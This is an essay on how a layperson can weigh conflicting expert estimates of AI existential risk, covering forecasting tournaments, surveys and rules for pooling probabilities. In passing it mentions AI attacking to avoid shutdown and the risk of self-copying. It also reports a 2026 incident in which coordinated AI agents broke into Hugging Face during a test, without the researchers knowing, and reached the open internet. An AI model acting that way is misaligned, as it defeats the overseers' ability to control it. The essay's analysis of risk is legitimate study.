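Most of the evidence about an adviser helps with one of these choices much more than the other:

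| Evidence | Whose ideas to examine | Whose probability to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments exchanged | Strong: look for points that able opponents can't answer | Weak: a good debater can defend a bad estimate |
| Agreement from others | Weak: a new idea has few supporters at first | Useful if they reached their views separately |
| Credentials | Useful for technical claims | Useful only for the parts of an estimate within the adviser's field |
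| Interests | Weak: a biased person can have a good argument | Useful for discounting predictable reassurance or alarm |
| Record of original ideas | Strong | Weak |
| Record of scored forecasts | Weak | Strong if the questions were similar |

When the layperson is choosing what to read, she shouldn't rule out a thinker because some of his predictions failed. She loses only an afternoon if his argument is bad, and she may learn about a danger that more cautious people missed. When she wants a probability, she should look for someone who has read the same argument, gains little from either answer and has a good record of scored forecasts. If that forecaster puts the risk at 15% and the thinker puts it at 60%, she should usually end up closer to 15%, even if the forecaster learned everything he knows about the danger from the thinker's book.

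She should be less confident in this choice when the forecaster's record covers only elections and next year's AI models, because skill at predicting those may not carry over to catastrophes. In that case neither adviser has the record she needs, so she shouldn't adopt either figure outright.

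## What AI experts disagree about and how their forecasts have fared

A layperson can easily find experts whose estimates of AI risk are much further apart than 15% and 60%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said in 2024 that AI had a 99% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) uses the two men to illustrate how divided experts are. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) Several groups of researchers have tried to find out what drives the disagreement, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts they collected.

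### Current estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, recently called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes both men in *The problem with P(doom)* and agrees with Hinton's second remark. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are more certain, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

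Some sceptics give a very low probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, refuse to give one. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in October 2026, they argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities because nobody has derived them from a validated model or method. Narayanan advises a large panel of AI forecasters, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general.

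Surveys show that less famous AI researchers also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* reports one from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. This matches the layperson's estimate, but a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more.

People also give different numbers because they are answering different questions. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions (GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030,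 Experts Warn* gives the deadline as 2030. These estimates are not directly comparable to Hubinger's similar figure, because "catastrophe" here included anything that killed a million people, cost $100 billion or did comparable harm, such as one very expensive cyberattack.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the panel that Narayanan advises. In May and June 2026 it asked about a far worse event, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

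The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Together these answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for all such events combined, whereas the specialists in the MIT study gave more than 10% to each of 18 kinds of catastrophe. The MIT definition is broader in one respect, since it also counts severe damage to democracy or privacy, but much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked and how.

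### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI or other dangers and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then experts discussed theirs with other experts and superforecasters with other superforecasters. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second discussion, after which everyone forecast again.

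The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar and the Institute report these medians for AI:

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
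| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians are rough. Still, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' median.

Different expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive explain only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of extinction risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. After the tournament, the Institute asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate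 of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

The rest concerned what such AI would do. Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, could use biological weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

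Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this task put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better, because that top fifth was only five people. And the superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew each other.

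The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament didn't bring the groups' views closer together. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project on AI alone, in which the Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023.

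The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks, they read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. All estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

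The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7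 percentage points to 21.5.

The rule that today's credence is an average of tomorrow's helps explain why the expected change is so small. Suppose a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. If the evaluators find them, the worried person will move to 45% and the sceptic to 4%. If they don't, the worried person will move to 20% and the sceptic to 0.25%. The gap will be 41 points in the first case and about 20 in the second. Weighted by the chance of each case, the average gap is 24 points, the same as today. The two can expect a test to bring them closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out. The participants mostly agreed about the next few years, so their dispute had to be about what would happen later.

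Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%. The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far beyond humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every last person would be difficult even for such a system, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

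The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The worried group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Because the question changed both the deadline and the definition of harm, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. But the answers do show that someone who gives 0.12% for this century may still think AI very dangerous. One sceptic said that for people like them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

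The researchers chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement. The worried participants came through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The project therefore doesn't show how common either view is. It is better evidence about why well-informed people keep disagreeing, because the usual explanations (too little time, too little interest, not having heard the other side) mostly didn't apply.

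### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on the subject, so Alexander's explanation may still fit them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, two thirds were academics and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

Many of the experts didn't know basic terms from the debate. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of controlling systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the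 rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on the subject.

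Field also tested whether reading an argument would change people's opinions. Each participant rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't show that any passage had an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result is consistent with that of the eight-week project.

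Worry and scepticism about AI risk also overlap more than public debate suggests. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Where the arguments part

What people know is a separate question from which claims they dispute. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many AI researchers and company heads. They used several language models to break each guest's argument about AI into premises and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

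They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In the contradictory pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
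| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and he points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how gradually AI will improve.

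Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them. The 9,182 pairs also come from fewer than 200 arguments, although Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. Two human reviewers checked how the models had broken down 200 arguments and had no objection to 196 of them. The result agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues found by a completely different method, which makes it more credible.

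### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI performance. The table gives the probability that each group assigned in 2022 to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
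| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts' average probability was about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. A layperson who had no idea beforehand which group understood AI progress better should now be about 72% confident that it was the experts. She shouldn't multiply the ratios for the four results, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved.

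The experts' advantage didn't extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simply extending recent trends. The experts may have expected rapid change in every field, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon removal.

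Both earlier and later forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

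In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks is a difference of two problems.

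The panel did somewhat better in spring 2026, when it forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours (measured by how long a skilled person would take), up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress could still stall, but the forecast will probably turn out too low again.

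Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds since 2022, when they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 they gave it an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it arrived by then, expected it around 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

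The comparison with 2022 is rough because the respondents and the definition of AGI were different. The 2026 question also asked whether most panellists would agree that AGI existed, so the answers are partly predictions of other people's opinions. Even so, superforecasters' views on the pace of AI progress have moved a long way towards those of the people they once disagreed with.

### What a good record on AI progress can show

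The worried experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters were. This gives a layperson some reason to trust them about extinction risk, because an AI would have to be powerful to wipe out humanity. If powerful AI is coming sooner than the superforecasters thought in 2022, their 0.38% estimate of that risk was too low even by their own reasoning.

But when they assumed AGI by 2070, their own estimate of extinction rose only by a factor of about four. On the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. So learning that AI is progressing quickly should raise an estimate by a factor of four or five at most, and by less for someone who half expected it. In the eight-week project, the worried group's final figure was more than 160 times the sceptics' (20% against 0.12%), and even ten years of correct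 benchmark predictions would leave most of that gap unexplained.

The Institute found no clear link in the tournament between how accurate participants' short-range forecasts were and how worried they were about long-range risk. This is weak evidence, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and all resolved within three years. More answers are due in 2030. For now, a layperson can't tell which estimate of extinction risk is right by finding out who forecast best.

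A record would be more informative if it covered the claims the two sides dispute, such as whether AI systems escape control and whether people can recover if they do. Harford makes the related point that we can observe small disasters and may learn something from them about large ones. The sceptics in the eight-week project said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would.

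They may have had one in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. This doesn't meet the terms of the crux about AIs copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, but it should make a sceptic take the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously.

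The same incident gives the worried side a reason to revise a different claim, about how well society would respond. OpenAI's head told staff that he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a slowdown. Some of the Institute's panellists had argued that smaller accidents would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If companies and governments follow through, society will have responded better than the worried participants expected. A single event can therefore make loss of control look both more likely and easier to recover from. Its effect on the estimated chance of extinction depends on which change is larger.

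### Missing information, different priors or different standards

Many AI researchers haven't encountered the main arguments, which explains some of the disagreement among them. Unfamiliarity explains very little of the gap between people who have studied each other's case for weeks and whose forecasts still differ by a factor of 160. Neither side has the information that would settle their dispute, because it is about the future.

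Different priors explain more of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. Raising a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and no argument or benchmark result is nearly that strong.

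The two sides also had different standards of evidence. The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor take a stricter version of the sceptics' position by demanding a validated method.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has a prior of 1% for catastrophe and gives the theoretical case for it a likelihood ratio of 25. She ends up at 20%. If her ratio were 1.2 instead, she would end up at 1.2%, and if only her prior were lower, at 0.1%, she would end up at 2.4%. She reaches 0.12%, where the sceptics finished, only when both numbers are lower. The disagreement therefore seems to come from both different priors and different standards for judging the argument, and the published figures don't show which matters more.

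A prior about something that has never happened is hard to test, but people's standards of evidence can be tested on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest finding out whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't. If they were less accurate on settled questions, a layperson would have a reason to discount an alarmed adviser's argument without judging it herself, while greater accuracy would be a reason to discount the sceptics' doubts.

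## How to combine advisers who contradict each other

When neither of two advisers has the record she needs, a layperson may want to learn from both. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves that nobody can consistently plan to adopt either adviser's figure if she hears only his, and to settle somewhere between the two figures if she hears both, unless she is certain that the advisers will agree.

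### Why nobody can defer fully to two people

Gallow's advisers are two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. He considers four conditions that a listener might want her credences to meet:

- She isn't certain that Al and Bert will give the same forecast.
- If she learns only Al's forecast, she adopts it.
- If she learns only Bert's forecast, she adopts it.
- If she learns both, she adopts a weighted average of them, with some weight on each.

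Each of the four conditions seems reasonable, but no credences that obey the laws of probability can meet them all. In Gallow's example of this, the listener knows that each forecast puts the chance of rain at either 1/3 or 2/3.

She defers to Al, so she expects rain on a third of the days when he says 1/3. On some of those days Bert also says 1/3. Any average of 1/3 and 1/3 is 1/3, so she expects rain on a third of those days too. She must therefore expect rain on a third of the remaining days, when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3.

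By the same reasoning applied to Bert, she must expect rain on two thirds of the days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. But she must also expect rain on only a third of those days, which is a contradiction. She can avoid it only by being certain that such days never happen.

Changing the weights doesn't help, because the argument uses the average only on days when the forecasters agree. Replacing full deference with Total Trust doesn't help either, since "at most 1/3" and "at least 2/3" also contradict each other.

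According to Gallow, the last three conditions make her expect Bert's forecast to match Al's on average, whatever Al says, and Al's to match Bert's in the same way. Suppose the highest forecast either of them ever gives is 90%. When Al gives it, Bert can't go higher, so his forecasts can average 90% only if he always says 90% too. The same is true of Al when Bert says 90%. So whenever one says 90%, the other must as well. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest forecast, and so on down, so the two must always agree.

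Gallow thinks it is a mistake to want to defer fully to both advisers. The listener could defer fully to neither. In his example, if she hears only that Al says 1/3, she moves to about 42%, because Bert might still say 2/3. Or she could rank them, following Al whenever she knows his forecast and using Bert's only as a clue to Al's. Ranking makes sense if Al knows everything Bert knows and more, but that is rarely true of two researchers who disagree about AI.

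She could also avoid the contradiction by not averaging when the forecasters agree, which Gallow finds implausible. He is right about Al and Bert, who discuss their forecasts beforehand. But suppose she starts at 50%, and each forecaster has separate evidence that favours rain by 2 to 1. Together their evidence favours rain by 4 to 1, so two forecasts of 2/3 should take her to 80%. She can then still adopt either forecast when she hears it alone, without contradiction. How she should combine two advisers therefore depends on whether they share their evidence.

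### Adopting a figure and adjusting everything else

The usual Bayesian account requires a layperson to have a credence in advance for every figure that every expert might announce. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, objects that real people have no such credences. For example, if your weather app shows a 30% chance of a hurricane in London, you probably have no prior opinion about London hurricanes to revise.

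He proposes treating the report as a constraint. Your credence in a hurricane becomes 30%, and your other credences change only as much as they must. If you had considered only rain and sunshine, and thought them equally likely, each now gets 35%.

The method also works for conditional reports. In one of Roussos's examples, a doctor tells Eva that people with a rare mutation have a 23% chance of ovarian cancer. Eva accepts this, but she still thinks her chance of having the mutation is only 1 in 1,000, so her estimate of her cancer risk barely moves from 4%. A layperson can use the same method when she defers to an adviser on only one part of his estimate.

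If one expert puts a probability above 50% and another puts it below 60%, a person can defer to both. But if she defers in turn to two experts whose figures conflict, she ends up with whichever figure she heard last. Roussos admits that his method can't resolve such conflicts, and suggests pooling the figures, asking the experts to reach a consensus, or ranking them.

### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a layperson equally trusts two advisers, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another who puts it at 0.12%. These were the final estimates of the worried group and the sceptics after their eight weeks of argument.

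The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. To take the geometric mean of the odds instead, she converts 20% to odds of 1 to 4 and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, and odds of 1 to 58 are a credence of about 1.7%. If a precaution is worth taking at any credence above 5%, she should take it on the first method and refuse it on the second.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when each figure applies to a different case and only one case is real. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

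The two advisers on AI could fit this pattern. Perhaps the worried one is right if AI soon escapes human control, and the sceptic is right if it improves slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. A layperson who thinks these scenarios equally likely should put the risk at 10%. If she gives the worried adviser's scenario only a 30% chance, she should put it at 6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging when one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you have no idea which to trust.

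Averaging the probabilities is also safer when one adviser may be wrong. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a billion, the average is about 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 30,000. Most people would still stay off the bridge, which fits the average better.

The drawback of averaging is that it almost ignores how low the lower figure is. If the sceptic had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. Someone who gives a very low figure may know something decisive. If you think there is a 20% chance that you left the oven on, and your husband, who has just been in the kitchen, says 0.12%, then 10% is too high. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests that this may be why the geometric mean has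 typically done better than averaging on real forecasts. But forecasters can test the geometric mean only on settled questions, and an adviser may give a very low figure because he is overconfident. A single adviser who said 0% would pull the geometric mean to zero, whatever the others said.

The geometric mean is exactly right only under special conditions. It is right, for example, if both advisers started at 50%, have separate evidence, and exaggerate that evidence by squaring the odds it supports. The worried adviser's actual evidence would then support odds of 1 to 2, and the sceptic's about 1 to 29. Multiplying these gives 1 to 58, which is the geometric mean of the odds they stated. Nobody has shown that experts on AI risk exaggerate this way, and few of them would start at 50%.

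If the advisers don't exaggerate, have separate evidence and share a prior, the layperson should multiply together the factors by which each adviser's evidence changed his odds. If that prior is 0.1%, the worried adviser's evidence must have multiplied his odds by about 250, and the sceptic's by 1.2. Applying both factors to the prior raises her probability to 23%, which is higher than either adviser's figure because even the sceptic has found slight evidence of danger.

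| Method | Result | Correct when |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | One of two equally likely pictures is right |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both started at 50% and squared the odds |
| Multiplied evidence, prior of 1% | 2.9% | Separate evidence, shared prior |
| Multiplied evidence, prior of 0.1% | 23% | Separate evidence, shared prior |

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that both kinds of mean can be inconsistent. With averaging, the result depends on whether the layperson averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an accident is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. She gets 25% if both advisers update on the accident and she then averages their figures, but 31% if she averages first and then updates. The geometric mean gives 6.5% in either order.

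But the geometric mean depends on how she divides the question. Suppose the worried adviser's 20% consists of 19% for AI escaping control and 1% for everything else, while the sceptic's 0.12% consists of 0.02% and 0.10% for the same two risks. If she pools each part separately and adds the results, she gets about 1% instead of 1.7%. Averaging gives 10% either way, but no formula avoids both problems.

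Averaging seems the better choice for these two advisers. They have read the same material, so she shouldn't multiply their evidence as if it were independent, and they disagree mainly about which general picture of the future is right. The weights then matter far more than the formula. Her estimate will be roughly 20% times the chance she gives the worried adviser's picture, or about 2% if that chance is 1 in 10. This also means alarmists can easily exploit averaging. An adviser who is certain of doom adds ten percentage points if she gives him a weight of 1 in 10, so she should give weight only to people she has independent reasons to respect.

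### When ten people copy one adviser

In the original example, an adviser's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the layperson's credence from 10% to 25%. Suppose ten more people warn her. If all eleven had judged independently and were equally reliable, she would multiply her original odds by 3 eleven times, which would raise her credence above 99.99%.

If the ten repeat whatever the adviser says, all eleven will warn her whenever he does. The chance of hearing eleven warnings is then 0.9 if catastrophe is coming and 0.3 if it isn't, the same as for his warning alone. The ratio is still 3, so she should stay at 25%.

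Copied opinions distort averages too. If eleven people say 20% and one sceptic says 0.12%, the average is about 18%. But if ten of the eleven copied the other one, there are only two independent opinions, and their average is about 10%.

Most people are only partly independent of one another, so disagreement within a close-knit group deserves more attention than agreement. Suppose a second adviser repeats the first half the time and otherwise judges for himself, just as reliably. The first adviser's warning brings her estimate to 25%. If the second also warns her, she should raise it to about 33%, compared with 50% if he were always independent. If the second doesn't warn her, he must have judged for himself, because a copy would have repeated the warning. She should then lower her estimate to about 4.5%, the same as if he never copied.

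Advisers can also share mistakes without copying each other's conclusions. If they all learned about AI from the same few books, an error in those books could mislead all of them. It is therefore more useful to ask what each adviser has read, and what they believed before reading it, than to count how many advisers agree.

### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who find the danger from AI implausible seldom spend their careers studying it. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists hear the argument for AI catastrophe, and 100 find it convincing. If 30 of those 100 become specialists, but only 9 of the other 900 do, about 77% of the specialists will be convinced, compared with 10% of the original group. A survey of the specialists would mostly reflect who chose to enter the field. Similarly, theologians' widespread belief in God is weak evidence that God exists, because few atheists become theologians.

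Selection also works in the other direction. People who think building advanced AI is reckless are less likely to take jobs building it, and those who do take the jobs have an interest in thinking it safe. But some people join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

A layperson can partly correct for selection by finding out how people came to their views. Suppose half of the researchers in a field started with an estimate of 20% and half with 30%. Each has done a study that had a 10% chance of justifying a ten-point rise, a 10% chance of justifying a ten-point fall, and an 80% chance of justifying no change. A layperson whose estimate is 20% meets a researcher now at 30%.

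If the researcher started at 20%, her study must have found something, and the layperson should move to 30%. If she started at 30%, her study found nothing, and the layperson should stay at 20%. If the layperson doesn't know where she started, there is only a 1 in 9 chance that the study found anything, so the layperson should move to about 21%.

The same reasoning applies to whole communities. Someone who has followed effective altruists for years may know which of their unusual beliefs came from research and which they held from the beginning. She can reasonably defer to them more than an outsider would on the beliefs that came from research, and on the others she should move towards what everyone else thinks. This isn't favouritism, because she would treat any other group she knew equally well the same way. But members of a group tend to remember their own beliefs as the result of careful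 thought, so she should look for a record of what people thought before they did the research, such as an old essay or forecast.

People who have ignored the subject have also made a judgement about it. A computer scientist who knows that specialists are alarmed but still doesn't read their work presumably expects their arguments to be bad. His opinion counts for something if he knows how the specialists formed their views, but for much less if he wrongly assumes that they were always alarmed.

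### Decisions that need no agreed probability

The layperson doesn't always have to choose between the pooled figures of 10% and 1.7%. Both advisers should support a precaution that is worth taking at any credence above 0.1%, and both should reject one that is worth taking only above 25%. She needs a pooled figure only when the threshold lies between the advisers' own credences of 0.12% and 20%.

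Even then, a compromise may do nearly as well as the best option on both views. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units. A full precaution would prevent it but means giving up 10 units, and a partial one would halve the risk for 1 unit. The table gives the expected loss, including what she gives up:

| Option | If the risk is 20% | If the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0.12 |
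| Partial precaution | 11 | 1.06 |
| Full precaution | 10 | 10 |

The partial precaution is never more than 1 unit worse than the best choice, while each of the other options could be about 10 units worse. She can choose it without deciding which adviser is right. This works only when there is a partial measure that gives up little. If halving the risk meant giving up 9 units, the compromise would be a bad choice on either view.

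Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides how little people know. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star, so what Lohn calls your Belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance.

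He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Using the two groups' estimates from the start of the eight-week project, about 0.1% and 25%, he shows that they could agree entirely about the evidence for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
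|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability here is the evidence for catastrophe as a share of all the evidence. Lohn made up these breakdowns to show what is possible, and he thinks the groups probably also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. But if the real answers looked like this, the groups should stop arguing about how AI could kill everyone and instead examine the reasons for thinking it won't.

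In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they count the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they count those remainders as evidence against catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the formulas can give strange results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on things nobody can measure.

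He also suggests that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy. That is risky, because any disaster nobody has studied has a Plausibility close to 100%, and no government can take expensive precautions against all such disasters. High Plausibility with low Belief is a better reason to pay for research. For example, if an AI company says it could always shut its systems down, a government could pay independent engineers to test that claim.

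## When the more capable thinker is an AI system

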